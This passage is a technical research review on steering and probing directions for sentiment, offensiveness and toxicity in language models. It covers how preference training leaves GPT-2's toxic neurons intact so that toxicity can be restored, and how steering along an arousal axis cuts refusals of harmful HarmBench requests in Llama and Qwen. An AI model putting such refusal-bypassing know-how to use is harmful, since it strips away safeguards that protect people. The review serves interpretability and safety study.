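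The choice of method also matters in newer models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. The range began with the plain difference in means, and later directions corrected increasingly for variation among texts with the same label. For both sentiment and truthfulness, the best direction for telling texts apart ranked a random positive (or true) text above a random negative (or false) one 96 to 98% of the time, compared with 60 to 89% for the difference in means. When Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at strengths that disturbed neutral text equally, steering worked best with directions closer to the difference in means.

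For sentiment, a direction in between seemed to steer 27 to 56% more strongly than the difference in means when researchers found the directions in Yelp reviews read as finished texts and tested the steering on different prompts. When they matched the two sets of texts, the advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. An experimenter who finds a good probe for offensiveness therefore can't assume it is also the best direction for changing the model's behavior.

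### Sentiment stored at commas

Tigges and colleagues took film reviews that contained at least one comma and that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. When they ablated the DAS direction at every token and layer, accuracy fell to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 38 of its 50 points above chance, or 76%. Ablating random directions changed accuracy by less than one point.

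Next they removed the direction only at the commas. Accuracy fell by 18 points, which is 36% of the 50-point margin above chance and nearly half of the total loss. Commas have no sentiment of their own, and the researchers hadn't selected reviews in which commas ended emotional phrases.

The researchers propose that the model summarises a phrase's sentiment at the comma that follows it. After "a dull and lifeless film", for example, attention components can copy the sentiment of the whole phrase into the comma's activation, and later tokens can get it from there without going back to "dull" and "lifeless". When the researchers replaced each comma's entire activation with that of an average comma, accuracy fell by 19 points, hardly more than when they removed the sentiment direction alone. Nearly everything the commas contributed to this task therefore seems to have been sentiment.

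How much of the total effect goes through commas depends on the measure. Another measure is the gap between the scores the model gives to "Positive" and "Negative" before it turns them into probabilities. Removing the direction everywhere shrank this gap by 71%, and removing it only at commas shrank it by 18%, about a quarter as much. Presumably the two scores were close for many of the reviews, so a small change was enough to switch the answer.

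A second experiment used stories about two people, one who loves parties and one who hates them, and had the model predict how one of them would feel about a gala. Swapping the phrases about loving and hating parties, while keeping the commas as they were, reduced the gap between the scores for "excited" and "nervous" by 38%. Swapping only the commas reduced it by 37%. Punctuation became more important as the story got longer. Swapping the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of swapping the phrases when no extra text followed the phrases, and 1.15 times the effect when 22 irrelevant tokens did.

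Other models seem to rely on punctuation to different degrees. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on short logic puzzles, then set activations to zero either at the full stops and question marks or everywhere else. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient for correct answers in 5 of 12 layers in GPT-2, 1 of 24 in a DeepSeek model, and none in a Gemma model. Logic puzzles may need different information from film reviews, so this doesn't show that Gemma fails to summarise sentiment. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) found that deleting commas and minor words such as articles from prompts consistently lowered scores on two benchmarks, even when the deleted words were irrelevant to the question.

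A model might similarly copy a swear word's offensiveness to the next comma, or to the marker at the end of the user's message. An experimenter who ablates the offensiveness direction only at the swear word would then leave the copies in place. Refusals might not change, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the direction has no effect on them.

### What a shared direction misses

Template reviews vary in sentiment and little else, whereas real texts also differ in topic, tone and intended reader. Du, Shi and colleagues (October 2026) tried to separate these influences in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4o invent everyday events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a reservation, each with a good and a bad outcome. GPT-4o then wrote up both outcomes in four tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and for four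 audiences (specialists, the general public, children and peers). Du and colleagues call each of these eight tones and audiences a "usage". After filtering, they had 221 events × 8 usages × 2 outcomes = 3,536 texts.

For each event and usage, they subtracted the negative version's activation from the positive version's. Both versions have the same event and usage, so the difference should mostly reflect sentiment. They averaged these differences over 155 of the events to get a shared sentiment direction for each model (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B). On the remaining events, the mean difference for tone or audience had a cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.98 with the shared direction.

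For individual pairs of texts, however, the shared direction accounted for only 17 to 30% of the squared length of the difference. Both results can be true because averaging cancels out whatever varies from pair to pair. Suppose the difference is (1, 2) for one pair and (1, −2) for another. Their average is (1, 0), which lies along the first axis, but that axis accounts for only 1 of the 5 units of squared length in each difference, or 20%.

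After removing the shared direction, Du and colleagues could still use what remained to identify the tone of new texts 11 to 36 percentage points more accurately than a strict baseline with shuffled labels, and the audience 5 to 33 points more accurately. The subtraction would have removed any effect of tone that was the same in both versions, so the remaining signal must come from tone changing how good and bad outcomes differ. The study doesn't show what share of the remainder this explains, and much of the remainder probably reflects the wording of particular events.

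The researchers also steered Llama's tone, using directions from which they had removed the shared sentiment direction. A blinded GPT-4o judge found the steered sentence a better match for the target tone than the control in 92.8% of comparisons. The sentence kept its positive or negative outcome in 150 of 152 cases. These tone directions came from differences between tones, averaged over good and bad outcomes, so the experiment shows that tone can change independently of sentiment. It is weaker evidence that the model uses the tone-dependent part of sentiment that the subtraction revealed.

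The researchers derived these directions entirely from texts that GPT-4o wrote, and none of the four tones was hostile or included swearing. Still, a single direction that works well on average can miss most of what distinguishes one negative text from another, and offensiveness depends heavily on tone and audience.

### Grief and friendly swearing

A message saying that someone's grandmother died last night offends nobody, but a sentiment direction would place it near an insult because it is very negative. Conversely, "You brilliant bastard, you fixed it!" contains a swear word but is warm and full of praise. Friendly swearing like this is common. According to Routledge's *Questions About Language*, research has found that people swear most often for social reasons, such as banter or showing that they belong to the same group. A review of 100 academic papers, summarised in CORDIS's *Is swearing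 actually good for us?*, also found that swearing can improve relationships when it expresses solidarity or joy.

Swearing is also an imperfect guide to whether a text is abusive. *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.46 between profanity alone and annotated toxicity. A direction that responded only to swear words would flag many friendly messages and miss insults that contain none.

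### How to tell the two apart

An experimenter could adapt the paired design of Du and colleagues by keeping the event fixed and varying sentiment, offensiveness and swearing separately:

| Text | Sentiment | Offensive | Swear word |
|---|---|---|---|
| You got the job! I'm so happy for you. | positive | no | no |
| You got the fucking job! I'm so happy for you. | positive | no | yes |
| You got the job, so I didn't. I'm heartbroken. | negative | no | no |
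| You got the job? They must have wanted an idiot. | negative | yes | no |
| You got the job! Those halfwits finally have a decent boss. | positive | yes | no |

People would have to rate the texts, since some readers might find the second one offensive. A sentiment direction should separate the positive texts from the negative ones, and an offensiveness direction should separate the last two from the first three.

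An experimenter who looks for an offensiveness direction by comparing insults only with neutral texts will find a direction that is mostly unpleasantness. In a toy model where the first number is unpleasantness and the second is offensiveness, neutral texts might be at (0, 0), sad texts at (4, 0) and insults at (4, 3). Subtracting neutral texts from insults gives (4, 3), which has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with unpleasantness. Subtracting sad texts instead gives (0, 3), which is purely offensiveness and has a similarity of 0 with unpleasantness.

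Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) faced the same problem in *The Pain Axis* when they looked for a pain direction in 25 models. They compared sentences about pain with neutral sentences and with sentences about fear, anger and disgust, things going badly, and harmless bodily sensations. They then removed the main patterns of variation among these comparison sentences from the direction. They also tested sentences about injuries in which the person feels nothing. These scored much lower than sentences about pain but higher than the other comparison sentences, so the direction still partly picked up injury. Friendly swearing could serve as the equivalent check for offensiveness, because it uses the same words without insulting anyone.

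Ablation could then test whether the model uses the two directions for different things. If so, removing the sentiment direction at every token should mainly harm the model's answers about whether each text is positive, and removing the offensiveness direction should mainly harm its answers to a separate question about whether the text insults anyone. If removing either one harms both kinds of answer equally, the two directions are probably the same.

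## Toxicity in GPT-2 before and after training against it

A sentiment direction can't separate an insult from sad news. Toxicity is closer to offensiveness than sentiment is, and researchers have mostly studied it as a problem with what models write. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) introduced a large set of unfinished texts for testing whether a model continues them with abuse, and many later studies use it. The paper found that further training made a model less likely to write toxic text unprompted, but prompts could still make it do so. That raised the question of whether what a model learned from toxic text can be fully removed.

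Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium, a 2019 model that only continues text. They found components that promote toxic words, trained the model to avoid toxic text, and checked whether the training had changed those components.

### Neurons that promote swear words and insults

The researchers first trained a linear probe on 561,808 online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. The probe used each comment's average activation in the last layer and classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, so they searched for parts of the model whose output points the same way as the probe.

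They searched the MLPs. Each of GPT-2 medium's 24 layers has an MLP with 4,096 neurons, and each neuron has two vectors, a key *k* and a value *v*. The neuron compares the incoming activation *x* with its key and adds a multiple of its value to the residual stream:

MLP(*x*) = Σ *mᵢvᵢ*, where *mᵢ* = *f*(*kᵢ*·*x*)

The function *f* leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns most negative numbers to nearly zero. The key therefore determines when a neuron is active, and the value vector determines what it adds. Adding a value vector raises the probability of tokens whose vectors point in a similar direction, so researchers can list the words each neuron promotes.

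Lee and colleagues took the 128 value vectors most similar to the probe. One promotes swear words along with "garbage" and "trash". Another promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", a third promotes "idiots", "stupid" and "smug", and a fourth promotes mostly sexual words. The probe measures all of these as one property, although people rate tabooness and offensiveness differently. The study didn't compare the probe with such ratings.

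To test whether these vectors affect the output, the researchers had GPT-2 continue 1,199 prompts chosen for producing extremely toxic text. As it generated each continuation, they subtracted a multiple of one vector from the last layer's activations. They scored the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 1 with Perspective, Google's automatic scorer. They also measured perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts ordinary text, because a large rise would mean the intervention had damaged the model.

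| Change to GPT-2 medium | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| Subtract the probe direction | 0.245 | 23.6 |
| Subtract one neuron's value vector | 0.305 | 23.3 |
| Subtract the main pattern shared by the 128 vectors | 0.268 | 23.5 |
| Preference training | 0.208 | 23.3 |

GPT-2's most likely next word after "You are such a piece of" was originally a swear word. Subtracting one value vector changed it to "work", and the model went on to write about working on something for a while.

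The main results don't include a comparison with subtracting a random vector of the same size, though the small rise in perplexity suggests that the subtraction left most of the model's abilities intact. The subtraction happens at the last layer, immediately before the model chooses a word, so subtracting a vector that points towards swear words will almost inevitably make them less likely. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the direction promotes toxic words, but weaker evidence about how GPT-2 comes to write them.

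Perspective is also an imperfect measure. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) reports that Perspective agrees with human raters 88% of the time at its usual threshold of 0.5, and that its scores change as Google updates it. Scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

### What preference training changed

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of continuations of the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. For each pair, training reduces this loss:

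loss = −log sigmoid(*β* log *P* − *β* log *N*)

*P* is the probability that the model being trained gives to the preferred continuation, divided by the probability the original model gave it. *N* is the same ratio for the rejected continuation, *β* is a constant, and the sigmoid function converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Before training, *P* and *N* are both 1 and the loss is 0.69. With *β* = 1, the loss falls to 0.22 if training doubles the probability of the preferred continuation and halves that of the rejected one.

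Lee and colleagues made 24,576 pairs of continuations to Wikipedia sentences. GPT-2 wrote the preferred continuation in each pair normally. For the rejected one, the researchers used their toxicity probe to push it towards toxic text. "Toxic" in the training data therefore meant roughly what the probe detects. The model stopped improving after about 6,000 pairs, and its toxicity on the test prompts had fallen by more than half.

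The toxic neurons were still there after training. Every set of weights in the model, including these neurons' keys and values, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. But the neurons were less active, because the activations reaching them had shifted and no longer matched their keys as well.

Suppose a toy neuron has the key (1, −1) and receives the activation (2, 1). Their dot product is 1, which GPT-2's function *f* turns into 0.84, so the neuron adds 0.84 times its value vector. If small changes in earlier layers move the activation to (1.2, 1.4), the dot product falls to −0.2 and the neuron adds only −0.08 times its value vector, even though its weights haven't changed.

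The shift came from tiny changes to many neurons in earlier layers. Most of these neurons were inactive on the test prompts, but an inactive neuron in GPT-2 usually has a slightly negative activation, not zero. A small change to its value vector still reaches the residual stream, scaled down and with its sign reversed. Thousands of these contributions added up to a consistent shift away from the activations that trigger toxic neurons. Because the toxic neurons remained intact, Lee and colleagues made the trained model as toxic as before with a small change to its weights.

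### How much the toxic neurons explain

Toxic neurons could become less active while text becomes less toxic without the first change causing the second. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested whether it does in GPT-2 medium and three newer models. Andrew Lee, who led the earlier study, is a co-author.

They ran each original model with only the 256 neurons most similar to a toxicity probe set to their average activations after DPO. If DPO worked by lowering these neurons' activations, this should have reproduced most of its effect. They scored the text with a different classifier, Detoxify.

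| Model | Original toxicity | After DPO | Toxic neurons changed | Share of DPO's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |

The toxic neurons explain about a quarter of the reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 and hardly any of it in Llama or Gemma. This is compatible with the earlier finding that subtracting a single neuron's value vector cut toxicity by a third. Subtracting the vector from the residual stream counteracts everything that points in that direction, whichever component wrote it, so it can have a larger effect than changing the neuron's activation, which affects only what that neuron writes.

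The rest of the reduction was spread over the whole network. After DPO, 52 to 58% of neurons pushed the activations less towards toxicity than before, and the others pushed them more. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that pushed less towards toxicity into four groups. In the toy numbers below, alignment is how far a neuron's value vector points towards toxicity, and a neuron's contribution is its activation times its alignment.

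| Group | Alignment | Activation before → after | Contribution before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, active | 0.5 | 2.0 → 1.9 | 1.00 → 0.95 |
| Toxic, slightly negative | 0.5 | −0.10 → −0.12 | −0.05 → −0.06 |
| Anti-toxic, active | −0.5 | 2.0 → 2.1 | −1.00 → −1.05 |
| Anti-toxic, slightly negative | −0.5 | −0.10 → −0.08 | 0.05 → 0.04 |

All four groups contribute less to toxicity after DPO, although activations rise in two of them. When the researchers gave all four groups their post-DPO activations, toxicity fell further than under DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral, and nearly as far in Llama and Gemma. The groups contain more than half of all neurons and leave out every neuron that DPO had moved towards toxicity, which makes this result less surprising. It still shows that the effect comes from many small changes that a short list of "toxic neurons" would not capture.

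The researchers also imitated DPO without training. They took the 55% of neurons most aligned with the probe in either direction and changed each one's activation by 1%. This lowered toxicity about as much as DPO did, or more, in all four models, though the text overlapped somewhat less with real Wikipedia continuations.

They then replaced the probe with a much cruder direction, the average vector of five swear words minus that of "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome". When they changed 60% of neurons, this reduced toxicity roughly as well as DPO, as measured by an automatic classifier. Because a direction made from a few swear words works this well, it is hard to tell whether such experiments reduce insults or mainly swearing. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it may take several directions to capture toxicity. In GPT-2, they found neurons that pushed towards toxicity along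 one direction and away from it along another.

Other training methods may change the toxic neurons more directly. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) used the paired data from the 2024 study but trained a second network to tell toxic tokens from harmless ones by their activations. They trained the language model to make those activations indistinguishable while preserving its predictions on harmless text. In GPT-2 small, this lowered toxicity to 0.096, compared with 0.151 for DPO, and the largest internal changes were in the neurons most aligned with toxicity. The small changes after DPO therefore seem to come from DPO itself rather than from a general limit on what training can remove.

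### Toxic training data can make toxicity easier to steer

Developers often filter toxic text out of training data, which could leave a model with a poor representation of toxicity. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by training versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Every version was trained on the same amount of clean web text, and posts from the abusive forum 4chan made up 0 to 25% of the total.

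The researchers hypothesized that a rare concept has to share its direction with more common ones, so steering it also disturbs them. They call this sharing entanglement and measure it as the largest absolute cosine similarity between a feature's direction and any other feature's. In a toy model with 12 features and only 4 dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled as they added more examples of it. The evidence from Olmo is less direct. Probes on its attention heads, the parallel units within an attention component, detected toxicity only about one percentage point more accurately on average when the model was trained with 25% 4chan data than with none, though more heads reached high accuracy.

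The effect on steering was much larger. The researchers steered the 30 best heads away from toxicity and scored the text from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts. ToxiGen's toxic prompts target minorities and other groups. The loss column measures prediction errors on ordinary web text, so lower is better.

| Training data | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
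| Clean | weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan posts was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was clearly less toxic than the clean model, at almost the same loss. The advantage was less consistent with stronger steering. The 4chan model with medium steering and the clean model with strong steering had similar losses, but the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen and slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. Adding more than 10% 4chan data made the steered models more toxic again.

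DPO also worked better on models trained on some toxic data. After DPO, the clean model scored 29.7 on RealToxicityPrompts and the model with 10% 4chan data scored 13.0. The best proportion of toxic data could be different for models larger than these small ones. Still, heavy filtering might leave a model with a poor representation of offensive words, which are already rare in public text.

### Choosing what to steer

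Researchers who steer a few attention heads usually choose the ones whose probes detect toxicity best. *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how far each head's output is both necessary and sufficient for toxicity, meaning that toxicity would disappear without it and appear with it. The estimate adjusts for context that all the heads share, such as the topic. But it still comes from recorded activations and rests on assumptions about that shared context, so the causal evidence comes from the experiments in which the researchers changed the heads.

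They compared the two ways of choosing heads in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using three datasets. Steering the causally chosen heads gave the lowest toxicity in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. For LLaMA-3-8B on prompts based on ToxiGen, it reduced toxicity from 0.250 to 0.183, while steering the heads chosen by probe accuracy reduced it to 0.208. Perplexity stayed at 13.0 with the causally chosen heads and rose to 19.4 with the probe-chosen heads. Fluency, which GPT-4o-mini rated from 0 to 2, rose from 1.50 to 1.74 with the causally chosen heads. It fell in some other cases. In Mistral-7B, it dropped from 1.65 to 1.49 with the causally chosen heads and to 1.04 with the probe-chosen heads.

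Steering probe-chosen heads also reduced toxicity, but less than steering causally chosen heads did. The difference was clearer when Wang and colleagues removed heads from LLaMA-3-8B instead of steering them. Removing the top 12 causally chosen heads lowered toxicity by 10%, and removing 36 lowered it by 16%. Removing the top 12 heads by probe accuracy raised toxicity by 3%, while removing 36 lowered it by only 4% and more than doubled perplexity. Many heads that contain readable information about toxicity therefore seem to contribute little to toxic text.

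Human ratings support the overall reduction in toxicity better than the advantage of causal selection. Two of the researchers rated 60 outputs per method without knowing which method had produced them. Their average ratings correspond to about 14 toxic outputs from the original model, 12 with probe-chosen heads and 11 with causally chosen ones. Steering also lowered LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 51.4% to 46.7%.

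### Steering only when necessary

Most text that a model writes isn't toxic, and steering it anyway can make it worse for no benefit. Conditional steering reduces this cost by adjusting the strength for each token. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, trained classifiers on 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences to estimate how toxic the current activation looks, and used the estimate *h*, between 0 and 1, as a dial:

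*x′* = (1 − *h*)*x* + *h* × steered *x*

If *h* is 0.1, the activation moves only a tenth of the way to its steered version. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, ordinary difference-in-means steering lowered toxicity from 25.5% to 13.7%, and conditional steering lowered it to 8.6%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 60.8% to 60.0% with ordinary steering and 59.8% with conditional steering. These losses were small partly because the researchers chose the strongest settings that kept losses of ability within a fixed limit. At higher strengths, MMLU accuracy and fluency dropped sharply.

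Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, also choose which numbers in an activation to change. They skip numbers that carry little information about toxicity and those that already look typical of harmless text. For example, if a number averages 2 in toxic text and 0 in harmless text, with equal spread, their method changes it only when it is above 1. In Gemma-3 4B, the method cut the share of toxic continuations to 0.48%, compared with 3.52% for conditional steering alone and 6.52% for the original model, again with a fixed limit on how much ability the model could lose.

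The effect of steering also depends on which tokens are steered. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing a fixed share of tokens to steer. When that share was small, the best method steered mainly in stretches where the text had been drifting away from the desired behaviour for several tokens. It changed behaviour more than choosing tokens at random and preserved fluency better.

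### Less toxic text is not refusal

GPT-2 doesn't refuse requests, and the preference training in these experiments only taught it to continue text less offensively. After that training, the most likely next word after "You are such a piece of" was "work", and the model carried on with a compliment instead of refusing to finish the sentence. The experiments therefore can't show whether the toxic neurons or the probe direction would affect refusal in a chat model.

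Some of the newer models can refuse, but the steering studies scored how toxic the models' text was and did not count refusals. Wang and colleagues encountered refusals only while building their dataset. LLaMA models refused to write the toxic paraphrases they needed so often that they used Vicuna-13B instead.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues came closer to testing refusal, using bananas as a harmless stand-in for toxic content. They steered a model away from sentences about bananas and towards 32 sentences of refusal. In their examples, the model stopped mentioning bananas and wrote about things like cheese or apples, but it did not refuse.

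In a chat model, a change in refusal could go unnoticed in toxicity scores. A polite refusal has low toxicity, so if steering turned 30 of 100 abusive replies into refusals, the average score would fall about as much as if they had become friendly and helpful. An experimenter has to count refusals separately to distinguish these outcomes.

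## Valence and arousal axes and their effect on refusal

In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) found one axis for valence and one for arousal inside three chat models. They compared them with human ratings of 44,728 words and counted refusals while steering the models along these axes. The study is relevant to offensiveness because valence and arousal are the best known predictors of how offensive and taboo people find a word.

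### From 27 emotions to two axes

The researchers started with GoEmotions, a collection of 211,225 text samples, each labeled with one or more of 27 emotions or "neutral". They kept the samples with exactly one emotion label and recorded the activation at the last token of each. At each layer, they took the difference between the mean activation for each emotion's texts and the mean for the neutral texts, which gave them 27 vectors. They then subtracted the average of the 27 from each vector and used PCA to reduce each emotion to a short list of scores *z*, one for each of the main components of variation.

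They also asked the model itself to rate the 27 emotion words for valence and arousal on a scale from −1 to 1. Llama-3.1-8B gave joy 0.90 for valence and 0.87 for arousal, anger −0.67 and 0.87, and sadness −0.80 and −0.60. A ridge regression then looked for weights *b* that turn an emotion's scores into its rating, by making this total as small as possible:

Σ (*b*·*z* − rating)² + *λ*‖*b*‖²

Here *λ* sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. The valence weights and the arousal weights each define a direction in activation space, and the researchers adjusted the two directions to be perpendicular.

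The largest component had a correlation of 0.89 with valence at one early layer, but no single component had a correlation above 0.54 with arousal. Combining several components in a regression raised the correlations to 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal, though these figures only measure how well the regression fits its own 27 data points. The emotions formed a rough circle when plotted on the two axes, the same arrangement that the psychologist James Russell proposed for human emotions in 1980.

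The data used to learn the arousal axis included few calm examples. Llama rated only sadness and disappointment below zero for arousal, and the next lowest were relief (0.00), remorse (0.07) and grief (0.20). GoEmotions has no label for contentment or serenity. Moving an activation towards "low arousal" may therefore move it more towards sorrow and regret than towards calm.

### How well the axes match human ratings

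The researchers gave Llama each of the 44,728 words on its own, measured its activation along both axes, and compared the results with human ratings from the NRC-VAD lexicon, a large crowdsourced collection. At the best layers, the correlation was 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal. Squaring these shows that the valence axis accounts for about half of the variance in human valence ratings, and the arousal axis for about 5% of the variance in arousal ratings.

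Sun and colleagues suggest that arousal depends more on context, which a single word can't provide. That is plausible, since Tikhomirova and Wulff's probes also improved when words appeared in sentences. Arousal also seems harder to recover in general. In *Examining Multilingual Emotion Network Topology and Probing Its Underlying Valence-Arousal Structure*, Ries, Deas and McKeown (2026) probed three other models in English, Spanish, French and Mandarin and found valence consistently easier to recover.

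But the low figure may also come from how the researchers built the axis. When they replaced Llama's ratings of the 27 emotions with human ones, the fit for arousal rose from 0.87 to 0.95. The old and new valence axes had a cosine similarity above 0.90 at every layer, but for the arousal axes the reported lower bound was only 0.65. The 0.23 therefore measures how well this particular axis matches people's ratings. A probe trained directly on word ratings might do much better.

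Most of the 44,728 words are ordinary vocabulary, so the correlations provide little information about swear words and slurs. The ratings may also reflect English speakers' feelings more than other people's. Ries and colleagues found that, for French and Spanish words, valence ratings of the English translations were easier to recover from the models than native speakers' ratings of the original words.

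### Steering the mood of a text

The researchers next steered Llama along the axes at every layer and token while it answered 130 emotionally neutral prompts, such as a request to describe someone opening a letter. An automatic scorer rated the valence and arousal of each answer from 1 to 5. This table shows the changes at the highest strength:

| Steering towards | Change in valence | Change in arousal |
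|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | +0.75 | +0.49 |
| Unpleasant | −0.73 | +0.22 |
| High arousal | negligible | +0.50 |
| Low arousal | negligible | −0.16 |

Steering along the valence axis clearly changes how pleasant the text is. The evidence that the arousal axis controls arousal is weaker, because steering towards pleasantness made the text about as arousing as steering towards high arousal did. Sun and colleagues note that people also find very pleasant or unpleasant language more arousing, so some overlap is natural. Steering towards low arousal made the text only slightly calmer, yet it had a large effect on refusal.

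### Steering refusal

The researchers measured refusal on three sets of requests. HarmBench contains harmful requests. OKTest and XSTest provided safe requests that a model might wrongly refuse, so refusing one is an over-refusal. WildGuard, an automatic classifier, judged whether each reply was a refusal.

Lowering arousal in Llama raised refusals from 20% to 86% on OKTest and from 8% to 86% on XSTest. Raising arousal lowered refusals on HarmBench from 87% to 5%. Valence had a less regular effect than arousal. On XSTest, steering towards unpleasantness raised refusals from 8% to 55% and steering towards pleasantness lowered them to 2%, but the pattern was less consistent on OKTest and HarmBench.

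Nine random directions changed refusal by no more than two or three percentage points. Six are straightforward controls, but the other three lie in the plane of the valence and arousal axes. Any direction in that plane combines the two axes, so most directions in it should noticeably change refusal. The effects might have cancelled out if the random directions differed from layer to layer, but the paper does not discuss this.

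More seriously, the largest effects came at a steering strength that often broke the output. At 0.45, the highest strength, 29–71% of replies were broken under arousal steering and 84–94% under steering towards unpleasantness. A garbled reply lowers the refusal rate without helping with the harmful request, so the drop from 87% to 5% doesn't mean that Llama fulfilled an extra 82% of the harmful requests.

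At strengths up to 0.20, fewer than 2% of replies were broken, but the effects were much smaller. Lowering arousal by 0.20 raised refusals on HarmBench from 86.5% to 91.5%, and raising arousal by 0.10 lowered them to 82.5%. Llama's other abilities barely changed in this range. For example, its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 39.2% to 37.8% at worst.

The two Qwen models needed about seven times the strength used for Llama to show a comparable change. At the strengths used for Llama, their refusal rates on HarmBench moved by only two or three points.

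| Arousal steering | Qwen3-8B refusals | Broken | Qwen3-14B refusals | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3.0 | 97.0% | 0.5% | 95.5% | 0.5% |
| −1.0 | 89.0% | 0.5% | 90.0% | 0.5% |
| none | 89.5% | 2.0% | 89.5% | 1.0% |
| +1.0 | 87.0% | 4.5% | 79.5% | 0.5% |
| +3.0 | 67.0% | 17.0% | 67.0% | 0.5% |

The best evidence that arousal steering changes refusal comes from Qwen3-14B, although the effect is weaker there. Its refusal rate fell by 22.5 points while nearly all of its replies stayed intact, so broken text can't explain the drop.

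### The explanation from refusal vocabulary

Sun and colleagues propose that an axis derived from emotions affects refusal through what they call lexical mediation. In their account, the words that typically begin a refusal, such as "sorry" and "can't", lie in a different part of the valence-arousal plane from words that begin a helpful answer, such as "sure" and "Here", so steering makes one group more likely and the other less likely.

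If we ignore the final rescaling step, a model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its last activation with a vector *u* for that token. Adding *αw* to the activation, where *w* is the arousal axis, changes the score by *α*(*w*·*u*). Suppose *α* is 2 and *w*·*u* is −0.2 for "can't" and 0.1 for "Here". The score of "can't" falls by 0.4 and that of "Here" rises by 0.2, so the odds of "can't" against "Here" fall to e^(−0.6), or about 55%, of what they were.

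Llama's refusals are formulaic. The opening "I can't" appeared in 77.1% of them and in none of its helpful replies. The researchers picked 21 tokens that were common in one kind of reply and rare in the other, and measured how arousal steering changed these tokens' probabilities at the start of replies to HarmBench requests.

| Arousal steering | Probability of a refusal token | Refusal token is the likeliest | Actual refusals |
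|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 96.8% | 97% | 93.5% |
| −0.10 | 92.5% | 94% | 90.0% |
| none | 89.6% | 91% | 86.5% |
| +0.10 | 86.0% | 88% | 82.5% |
| +0.30 | 65.4% | 68% | 59.5% |

The probability of a refusal token and the actual refusal rate move closely together, which almost any explanation would predict, not just this one. If steering made Llama comply for some other reason, it would also make Llama less likely to start its reply with "I can't".

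The positions of the refusal and compliance tokens give weaker support. The vectors of refusal tokens averaged −0.011 for valence and −0.007 for arousal, while those of compliance tokens averaged 0.012 and about zero, so the groups differ about three times as much in valence as in arousal. If these positions explained the results, valence should have controlled refusal more strongly, but arousal had the more regular effect. The paper also reports the angle of the difference as 256°, which would be almost entirely arousal, but the averages give an angle of about 197°, which is mostly valence.

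### Freezing the refusal words

To test whether refusal depends on these words, the researchers kept the scores of the 21 tokens fixed at their first-step values for the rest of each reply. As a control, they did the same with 21 random tokens.

| Tokens frozen | Refusals without steering | Refusals with arousal at −0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 90.0% |
| 21 random tokens | 86.5% | 90.0% |
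| 21 refusal and compliance tokens | 26.0% | 44.0% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that freezing the tokens made both ordinary refusal and the effect of steering collapse. The figures fit the first conclusion but not the second, since steering raised refusals by 3.5 points normally and by 18 points with the tokens frozen. Some of that difference may be because a refusal rate of 86.5% leaves little room for an increase.

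This result doesn't refute their explanation either. If steering was already on when the researchers recorded the first scores, the frozen values already included its effect, and steering could still act through the refusal tokens. A cleaner test would steer the model while holding those tokens at their unsteered scores. If the vocabulary explanation is right, steering should then have little effect on refusal.

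Freezing the scores may also have garbled the replies. "I" usually has a very high score at the start of a refusal, and freezing that score might make the model repeat "I". WildGuard might not count such a reply as a refusal. Random tokens normally have low scores, so freezing them would not cause this repetition, and the random-token control could not reveal the problem.

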